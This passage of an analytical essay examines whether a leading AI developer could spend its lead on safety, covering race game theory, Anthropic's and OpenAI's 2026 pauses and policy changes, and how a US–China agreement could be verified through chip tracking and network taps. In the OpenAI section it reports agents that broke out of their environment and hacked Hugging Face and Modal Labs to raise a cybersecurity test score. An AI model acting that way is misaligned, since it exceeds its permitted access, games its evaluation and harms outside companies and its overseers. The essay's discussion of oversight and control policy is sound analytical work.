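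If automation speeds up both companies equally, the leader gets further ahead in capability but gains no extra time for safety work. If only the leader speeds up, the time it could spend on safety doubles. If it also halves the other company's copying, that time doubles again. The gap takes many months to settle at these levels, so a short takeoff might end before then.

It therefore matters whether followers can automate their research too. At present they can, partly with American models. Alibaba used Claude to develop its training systems and study new model designs, and Z.ai used it to write tasks and choose training data. Open-weight models provide similar help without an account at an American company. Followers have fewer chips to run these assistants on, so they should gain less than the leaders, but their research can still speed up.

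The evidence so far does not show that leads, measured in months, are growing. By most measures, Chinese models are no further behind than their average since 2023, even though American companies have used AI heavily in their research this year. Research automation may be too recent to have had its full effect. To lengthen its lead through automation, a leader would have to keep its best research models to itself, which would also keep them from nearly everyone who might check them.

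### Secrecy and checking

A developer that wants to protect its lead should hide its best model, say little about its methods and let few people near its computers. But then nobody outside can see whether it is using its lead to run safety experiments or to train a much stronger model. A careful leader would look much like a reckless one, so rivals would have little reason to slow down for either.

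If a leader publishes its training methods, outsiders can look for hidden dangers and secret loyalties, but competitors can use the same methods. Kokotajlo can recommend publishing almost everything because Plan A is meant to let several companies reach the same level. A company that depends on a nine-month lead would give away much of it by following that advice.

A company could partly get around this by publishing how much of its compute goes to safety without publishing what it learned about training. It could also let outside evaluators see its models and records in confidence, as Amodei proposes. Evaluators add a few people who could leak secrets, and very strict security would make their work harder, but these drawbacks are much smaller than those of publishing everything. Outside evaluation works best when the people who need reassurance trust the evaluators. An American regulator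 might accept a report from an American evaluator, but the Chinese government would probably want to send its own inspectors, and the company most wants to keep its methods from them.

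## Whether a leader would slow down and how rivals would respond

A developer with a lead may decide not to use it for safety work. Rivals get closer while it slows down, and they may respond by overtaking it, slowing down as well, or attacking. Researchers have built simple models of this choice, and in 2026 the leading companies began facing it in public.

### How competition uses up safety

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ in capability, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and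 otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity towards each other, ranging from 0, where they don't care who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader chooses this much safety, up to the maximum of 1:

*leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity*

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30 percent chance of success. If it stays behind, there is a 60 percent chance that the leader succeeds, which the second team values half as much as its own success. The two options are equally good for the second team, so it has no reason to cut corners. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would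 overtake it. With enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 percent.

This result partly supports the claim that a lead held by careful developers is enough, since a longer lead produces a safer winner. But competition limits how much safety the leader can choose without losing its lead, and a small lead over a hated rival leaves room for very little. Adding more teams makes this worse because it shrinks the typical gap between first and second. With enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

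Knowing more about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. In the model, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 percent if the two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterward, so they use the information only to work out how many precautions they can skip. The race also ends when one team wins, so the model leaves out the risk from a careless rival that finishes six months later.

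### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the American companies' position this way. Carlsmith thinks the comparison can make the situation look more hopeless than it is.

He imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 percent, perhaps because you trust your own precautions more. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent. When the rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too, since winning gives you a lower risk and a world you prefer. When the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and a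 better position afterward may not be worth that.

Carlsmith doesn't assign values to the outcomes, but suppose for illustration that a world led by your country is worth 1 to you, a shared world 0.75, a world led by the rival 0.5, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average value you can expect.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
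|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A country's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. If the rival has the same preferences, this is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both going slowly and both rushing are stable outcomes, so which one occurs depends largely on what each country expects the other to do.

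The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if you hate the rival enough. If a world led by the rival were as bad as extinction, and a shared world were worth only 0.5, going slowly together would be worth 0.45, less than the 0.50 from rushing alone. With the other numbers unchanged, the game stays a stag hunt as long as a world led by the rival is worth more than about 11 percent of one led by you.

Whether a slowdown is stable also depends on what the countries do with the extra time. For the values in the table, going slowly has to reduce the risk to below about 33 percent. If it reduced the risk only to 40 percent, rushing alone would again be the better choice. A slowdown that produces little safety research is therefore less stable as well as less useful.

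Carlsmith adds that some leaders may not believe in the danger. They would rush whatever anyone else did, and would not want a joint slowdown even if they could have one. The expectation that a rival will race can also be self-fulfilling. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause," Axios reported. If Chinese officials say the same about Americans, both countries will race even if each would have slowed down for the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a country that races to protect itself may create the threat it fears.

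#### How the size of the lead matters

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a lead to this kind of game. Two countries each choose to race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, or to pause and take full precautions. The result can be any of four situations:

- **Harmony:** Catastrophe looks so bad that both countries pause whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** Each country pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
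- **Preemption:** Both countries race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe.
- **Subversion:** The leader pauses, but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A simplified example shows why evenly matched countries are tempted to race. In this example, the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win. If only one races, it is sure to finish first, with an 85 percent chance of a safe win and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. When the rival pauses, pausing is therefore better only if catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival is already racing, pausing leaves the 15 percent risk in place and gives up any chance of winning. A country with a very large lead can pause more easily because it will probably win anyway.

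Roussel and colleagues find that preemption dominates when countries are nearly level, which is discouraging for companies only a month or two apart. A larger lead makes the leader more likely to pause, but it doesn't guarantee that the follower will pause too.

The model also suggests that recent progress could push countries toward or away from a race. They race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, and AI's recent achievements should increase that confidence. But those achievements and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face may also convince them that losing control would be terrible. Roussel and colleagues think this second effect is growing and cite surveys of experts and the public. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the surveys they cite provide little evidence of what the American and Chinese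 governments believe.

### Two firms that can change speed

Real developers can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can do this at any moment. Each chooses a development speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research raises a threshold at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI is at or below this threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

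A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's improves. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, as fast as safety research allows.

The result depends on how dangerous it is to go above the threshold:

- **Low risk:** Racing is stable, and firms that start level cannot settle into permanent pacing.
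- **Middling risk:** Both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- **High risk:** Pacing is stable and racing is not.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about profit. If the owners also cared about the people a disaster would kill, the firms would be willing to slow down at lower levels of risk.

#### A case with constant risk

Suppose the chance of disaster above the threshold is a constant *λ* a year, and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. If they start level at the threshold, these are the values of the two courses, measured in years of current profit:

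*racing together = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)*

*pacing together = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))*

Firms do better by pacing than by racing when the yearly risk, *λ*, is greater than the extra growth from racing, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed (*g* = 0.5) and racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year (*α* − *β* = 0.1), the cutoff is a yearly risk of 5 percent.

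In this model, pacing is stable when the risk is above 5 percent, but racing also remains stable until the risk reaches (1 − *g*)*α*, or 15 percent if *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2. Between 5 and 15 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone if its rival is determined to race.

The next table uses these numbers and a discount rate of 15 percent, all of them invented. For firms that are level with each other but already above the safety threshold, the last column gives the longest they would both pause while safety research catches up.

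| Yearly risk | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Stable outcomes | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing | 11 months |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing | 3.2 years |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Pacing | 5.2 years |

The last column matters most to anyone who expects alignment to take a long time. A pause slows the firms' growth and doesn't remove the danger from AI they have already built. At a 10 percent yearly risk, they would wait three years for safety research to catch up but not four. If that research took a decade, profit-seeking firms would keep racing even at 20 percent, and a law or treaty would have to make them wait.

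The cutoff is also higher when racing is more profitable. If racing made both firms' profits double every year, which means *α* − *β* is about 0.69, pacing would be worth more than racing only if the yearly risk were above about 35 percent. The model works for growth this fast only if the firms are extremely impatient. Still, AI companies expecting a boom may not find slowing down profitable unless they see a yearly risk far above 5 percent.

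#### What happens to the lead

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader slows down or stops, sometimes after racing a little further, and the two firms pace together once they are level. The leader is willing to lose its entire lead because it expects its rival to slow down once it has caught up.

A developer with a lead is supposed to be able to use it up by slowing down, without falling behind. In this model, the rival still catches up, and the outcome depends on whether both then choose to pace themselves rather than race. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has gained a short period of safety and lost its advantage. In one mid-range example, slowing down first would leave the leader only about 1.5 percent worse off than racing immediately, so a modest tax on racing, or a little concern for other people's lives, could persuade it to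 slow down.

In the model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but a real leader that slowed down could move chips and staff from capability research to safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, so a leader that used its pause this way might also make its rival more willing to join. But when risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

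#### Models that companies keep secret

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models privately and reveal them only after a delay. Such a firm can pretend to pace its development while it races. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close.

With the numbers in the table and a 6 percent yearly risk, pacing survives even if firms can hide their progress for up to about a year. At 10 percent, it survives even if they can hide it for nearly six years, because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile. But at 5.2 percent, just above the cutoff, pacing collapses if they can hide it for two and a half months. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when firms only slightly prefer to cooperate.

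Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies as a remedy. This appears to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis can respond to what they see. A firm has less to gain from cheating if its rivals will soon see it and start racing. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is probably the better guide to how they would behave under a pacing agreement. The same reasoning applies between countries only if each can check what the other is doing.

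### Racing harder, or attacking

Fear of falling behind can make a rival reckless even if it doesn't believe the leader is about to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with pairs of people who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The experiment found that players' early actions, their opponents' actions and a fear of falling behind could all drive unsafe choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the behaviour.

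A leader therefore has reason to worry about how its lead affects others, since a follower that feels it is losing may drop precautions. But players in the experiment risked only their own outcomes, whereas an AI disaster would harm everyone. A government with nuclear weapons and thousands of advisers may also behave differently from a person in a game.

It is unclear how hard China is racing. Roussel and colleagues describe an American think tank's argument that a moratorium would give China an advantage. The think tank pointed to Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is more hopeful, concluding that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Both can be true, because a company's ambitions are not necessarily its government's policy.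 If Beijing has not yet committed to racing, an American rush could still lead it to do so.

#### Threats of sabotage

A country that cannot catch up could attack the leader's AI project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that this threat could enforce restraint without a treaty. If the United States or China seemed close to dominance through AI, the other could sabotage or destroy its data centres. Each would know this, so neither would try for dominance.

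In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that governments would attack a rival's AI project to stop it. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They concede that a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a new crisis could start in Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

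The threat may therefore be weakest while there is still plenty of time to slow down, and strongest in an emergency, when a mistake is most likely. Governments would also have trouble judging when to act, because they can't count AI capability the way they count missiles and may disagree about who is ahead.

Sabotage is also a poor way to deal with a leader that has paused for safety. The leader would lose part of its lead and the computing power it needed for safety work, and it might resume racing as soon as it could. Rivals may mistake a paused leader for one that is still racing, so a leader that wants to use its lead safely has to convince them that it has slowed down.

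#### Whether the race defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a broader argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, a race to superintelligence increases the danger of both a great-power war and a loss of control, so restraint by both countries is the only sound strategy. The main reason to race is that superintelligence might give its owner overwhelming power. But the more power it might give, the more reason a rival has to attack before it is finished. An AI that could overpower another country might also be able to overpower its developers.

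This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to win the race and control everyone else's AI afterward, but less so for someone who wants a modest lead to finish alignment, since that frightens rivals less. The argument for restraint is also weaker if alignment turns out to be easy. Even if racing is a mistake for every country, governments may still race because they misjudge the danger or each other.

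### What companies have done

#### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, was the clearest promise by a leading company to slow down regardless of what its competitors did. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

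Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

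In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds:** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that newer models were out before the results arrived.
- **Politics:** The American government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
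- **Cost:** One company might be unable to build the safeguards needed for more advanced models. RAND had described its highest level of security as currently impossible, and likely to need help from national security agencies.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

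Anthropic changed the policy before competition had forced it to decide whether to pause and risk falling behind, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its promise. But rivals have little reason to rely on a pledge that a company can withdraw when keeping it starts to look like a disadvantage. The change also fits the theory of a stag hunt, in which slowing down regardless of what others do is a bad choice if they race, but a promise to slow down if others also slow down can be worth keeping.

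The new policy includes promises of that kind. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own work until its precautions match theirs. Anthropic will also delay development as needed to contain the risk if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay will end when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

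"Highly capable" roughly means able to fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, which suggests that its models may be near that level. But public scores put Anthropic between one month behind OpenAI and two months ahead, which isn't clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. The commitment to use up a lead could therefore have no effect when it is most needed. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

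#### OpenAI's pause

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that the agents that broke out and hacked Hugging Face had also hacked another company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios later described a narrower pause that covered parts of OpenAI's frontier development.

The pause is good evidence that a company will stop some work after a frightening accident, even with a competitor close behind, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for months over a danger that had not yet caused harm. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and by mid-month the model led Epoch AI's index. If the pause set OpenAI back, the effect was too small to show.

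Altman told reporters that he had talked to the White House about the need to slow down and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had also tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still oppose rules that would bind it first. Its rivals and the public will probably learn more from its lobbying than from its statements.

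#### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Pressure on Anthropic grew in the autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to self-improving superintelligence. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February change to the scaling policy and accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Days later, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

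On November 30, Anthropic announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day waiting period. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress in January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

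The staff moves may matter more than the delay, which the AI Futures Project estimates will postpone dangerous AI by only a few days. Researchers who permanently leave capability work slow it down for longer than six weeks and speed up safety research. Their effect is hard to judge without knowing what share of the capability teams moved.

Nolan presents Amodei's proposed waiting period as partly an answer to the critics. In the November essay, Amodei also defended Anthropic's general strategy, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic tries to show that precautions are practical, so that competitors adopt them to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says the strategy does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, but he admits that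 it works better when Anthropic is ahead and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

The record supports part of his argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months of the first version. After Anthropic agreed to bring in outside evaluators, the White House accord encouraged other companies to do something similar. Rivals can copy these measures without losing much of their competitive position. But a rival that copied a long delay would give its competitors time to overtake it, which is why Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause.

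## Whether a global agreement could be checked and kept

A binding agreement would delay every developer at once, so none would fall behind its rivals. But a government might hide chips from inspectors, and better algorithms might make even a small number of them dangerous. A new president might also withdraw from the agreement. Supporters of global restraint therefore have to say how long an agreement would hold, just as supporters of a lead have to say how long it would last.

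### How inspectors would check

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both rely on finding and watching chips, because frontier training takes thousands of them and they are much harder to hide than software. Plan A's version, as Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten, comes down to four steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They find the chips that already exist.
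3. They move nearly all of these to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can enter.
4. They install equipment there that shows what the chips are doing.

New chips are the easiest part to check, since only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors at the factories would check that every chip went to a licensed customer. American export controls already attempt something similar, with mixed results. Huawei got more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by buying through shell companies, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. In June the Washington think tank FDD (2026) complained that new Commerce Department guidance did not require chip producers to check whether their orders would reach Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. A joint system should have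 fewer gaps, because China would help enforce it.

Most existing chips are in enormous data centres, and investigators could trace many of the others through the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC. Scher and colleagues would also monitor electricity use, carry out surprise inspections and rely on whistleblowers and spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that satellite pictures sometimes contradict companies' announcements about construction, though satellites can't count the chips inside a building. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips.

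Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to check a global agreement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, in indictments and investigative reports, that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The true total could be more than five times that. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, together worth about $13.4 million, the price of a few hundred H100s.

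Treaty inspectors would do better than these outsiders, since they could demand records and enter buildings. But China would have to declare chips it had obtained illegally. It might refuse unless the United States promised not to confiscate them or prosecute the buyers.

#### Watching what the chips do

Developers can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model, so inspectors also need to know how the chips are being used. Some of the technology for checking this already exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that a chip can prove that it is a genuine Nvidia product with current security updates, and that a protected area inside it can prove which program it is running. But to rely on these proofs, China would have to trust Nvidia's chips to report accurately, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

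*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a way around this. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out the first part of it. The whole system would run roughly as follows:

1. Devices called network taps sit on every wire that carries data into or out of the data centre. They compute a fingerprint of the data, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data later.
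2. The inspectors keep the fingerprints. The company keeps the data, which may contain trade secrets and customers' messages.
3. The inspectors later pick some records at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. A sealed facility repeats the work on several kinds of computer, so that nobody has to trust any one of them. It reveals only what both countries have agreed to reveal, such as whether the chips were running an approved model or training a new one.

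Random checks are good at catching large violations. If 1 percent of the records came from forbidden training and inspectors checked 500 at random, they would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing it. If only one record in 10,000 did, they would miss it about 95 percent of the time. The method therefore suits a ban on big training runs much better than a ban on small experiments.

The cost of verification should be manageable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01 percent to the site's cost, although tapping the traffic between the chips inside is harder. Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), estimates that the whole scheme would cost under $10 billion for the initial equipment, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

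Time is a bigger problem. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop whose participants were still planning small demonstrations. They also found that the taps may conflict with the strictest protection against theft, which may require companies to encrypt the traffic that the taps need to record. Alexander expects the equipment to be ready in one or two years. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres in person.

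| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Control of new chips | Few factories, export licences, sales records | Joint inspectors in the factories |
| Count of existing chips | Sales records, satellite pictures, intelligence | Compulsory declarations and a right to inspect |
| Relocation | Large commercial data centres | Licensed sites open to both countries |
| Monitoring | Chips that can prove what they are running | Tested network taps and sealed checking facilities |

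### What a hidden project could do

The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid as many chips as it could, a covert project using them would need more than a decade to start its own AI takeoff and gain a decisive advantage. A more detailed estimate, quoted in the discussion of the project's *Additional research for Plan A*, is that a competent Chinese effort beginning a year before the deal could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating.

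The 1.4 percent is a share of the world's chips, not China's. If China had a tenth of the total, hiding that much would mean hiding about a seventh of its own. Inspectors could therefore miss quite a lot inside China and the estimate would still hold, which makes it easier to believe.

The stock could still be large. The project's median was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, more than twice Epoch AI's middle estimate for everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Even so, one of Plan A's designers wrote in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that a covert project would have only about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. The designer gave such a project about a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

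These figures assume that the deal starts a year before AI can fully automate coding, as it does in the scenario. A member of the project wrote under *Additional research for Plan A* that covert projects are "much more worrying" if the deal starts when AI can already fully automate coding, or later. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt the estimate today. Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, but Plan A's deal takes effect in 2029. If their forecast is right, a deal on Plan A's schedule would come too late for the reassuring figures to apply.

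The estimate also allows for only one year of preparation. IFP reports that Huawei stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory when word of American controls on it leaked nearly six months early. Treaty negotiations could easily give more warning than that leak did.

Another assumption is that the hidden team cannot get much help. This requires that monitors stop it from using the legal, expert-level AI systems for its research, and that nobody discovers a far more efficient way to build AI. One reader objected that a human brain needs roughly one petaflop, a thousand trillion operations a second, so 1.5 million H100s could in principle run more than a million brains. Answering a similar worry, a designer said that such leaps seem to be rare and that researchers have long tried to copy the brain without success. That forecast is reasonable, but the whole agreement would depend on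 it. The project's team acknowledges substantial uncertainty and says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

### Better methods and the life of an agreement

Hidden chips become more dangerous as researchers find ways to do more with less compute. Published estimates of how far the compute needed for a given ability falls each year range from about twofold to sixtyfold. If the fall is steady, the time until a small stock of chips is enough is:

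*years = log(how many times too small the stock is) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)*

The table applies this to two cases. In the first, a covert project tries to match what the leading companies could do when the deal began, using a thirtieth of the compute they had then. In the second, someone tries to use 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites, to do what took 100,000 H100s when the deal began. The 100,000 figure is invented.

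| Yearly fall in compute needed | Covert project | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8 years | 22 years |
| 3 times | 3 years | 8 years |
| 10 times | 18 months | 4 years |

For the covert project to take ten years to catch up with that starting point, the members would have to hold the yearly fall to a factor of about 1.4, well below most recent estimates. But the AI Futures Project's decade is for getting well beyond the starting point, which is harder, and research restrictions should slow the fall. Some improvements may also work only on large clusters, which would give inspectors more time. Still, Alexander accepts that once an ordinary university's computers can train a dangerous AI, countries that distrust each other cannot make an agreement work.

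#### Restricting research

People who agree about controlling chips still disagree about controlling research ideas. Plan A would make companies publish their methods, which would give them less reason to pay for discoveries that their competitors will get for free. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's designers has since conceded that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulation. Another reader worried that a published technique could make existing open-weight models dangerous, and nobody could recall those models.

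In the same discussion, a supporter of secrecy proposed security clearances for advanced AI researchers and criminal penalties for passing on results. Chinese officials would also work in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. The supporter noted that Washington has restricted publication on military radar since the Second World War, and that AI advanced quickly because companies gave ideas away, as Google did with the transformer. The radar rules are only a partial precedent, because they were meant to keep knowledge from foreign powers, whereas an AI agreement would also have to stop the American and Chinese governments from using what they knew.

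Another participant doubted that any regulator could judge research well. They imagined an American agency of 200 people trying to work out whether an Indian company's paper hid a real advance, while companies elsewhere copied it and the president was busy with something else. They guessed that rules on research would slow algorithmic progress by at most half. Even that would be useful, because halving the pace from threefold a year would give inspectors about six years instead of three in the covert-project case.

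This participant would rather destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and their machines, because governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas. If the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training a frontier model might take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate again. One of Plan A's designers thought this could be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of legal expert-level AI, might matter a great deal in one that had given up advanced chips. The reply was that most chips break after about five years and the project would have nowhere to buy more.

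A ban on publication is the hardest of these measures to check, because two researchers can talk without leaving any record and a secret government laboratory would not publish anyway. The ban could still help by leaving that laboratory with less outside research to build on.

### How long agreements last

Politics may be a greater danger to an agreement than cheating. The designer who gave a covert project a 10 percent chance put the chance of the deal dissolving or badly degrading before 2040 at around 50 percent. That is about 6 percent a year if the risk is constant over the eleven years from 2029. At that rate, an agreement would have about a 21 percent chance of lasting 25 years and a 4 percent chance of lasting 50. A complete halt might be either more stable or less stable than Plan A, but these odds are discouraging for anyone who thinks alignment needs several decades.

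Alexander's historical examples are nuclear agreements. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 1994, with a gap of about 14 months between the two treaties. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and New START expired in February 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018.

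Both of Alexander's examples failed because the governments fell out or one of them changed its mind, not because inspectors missed a secret arsenal. President Obama had never put the Iran agreement to the Senate as a treaty, so President Trump could leave it without asking Congress, and better monitoring equipment would not have prevented that. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, so these two examples don't establish how long agreements usually last.

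The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A country that left START would have needed years to build enough new missiles to matter, but one that left an AI agreement could start training the same week, possibly with many more chips than it had when it joined. The country leaving the AI agreement might also hope for a decisive advantage, which a few hundred extra warheads would not give it.

Kokotajlo sees differences between AI and nuclear weapons that favour an AI agreement. He told Rodriguez and Cox that he thinks AI built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on its makers, whereas nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off in their owner's hands. A president might also be able to use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, but could not use nuclear missiles that way. Each country would therefore have its own reasons to hold back, but only if its leaders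 believed in the danger.

He prefers a comparison with the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two governments' staffs planned together constantly while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. The alliance shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trust, but it lasted only about four years and fell apart soon after the two countries beat their common enemy.

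### Washington and Beijing in 2026

In September the United States and China held the first AI dialogue within their trade talks, China's commerce ministry announced, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had talked about sharing information on AI risks and warning each other of threats.

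President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the same things but replaced "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

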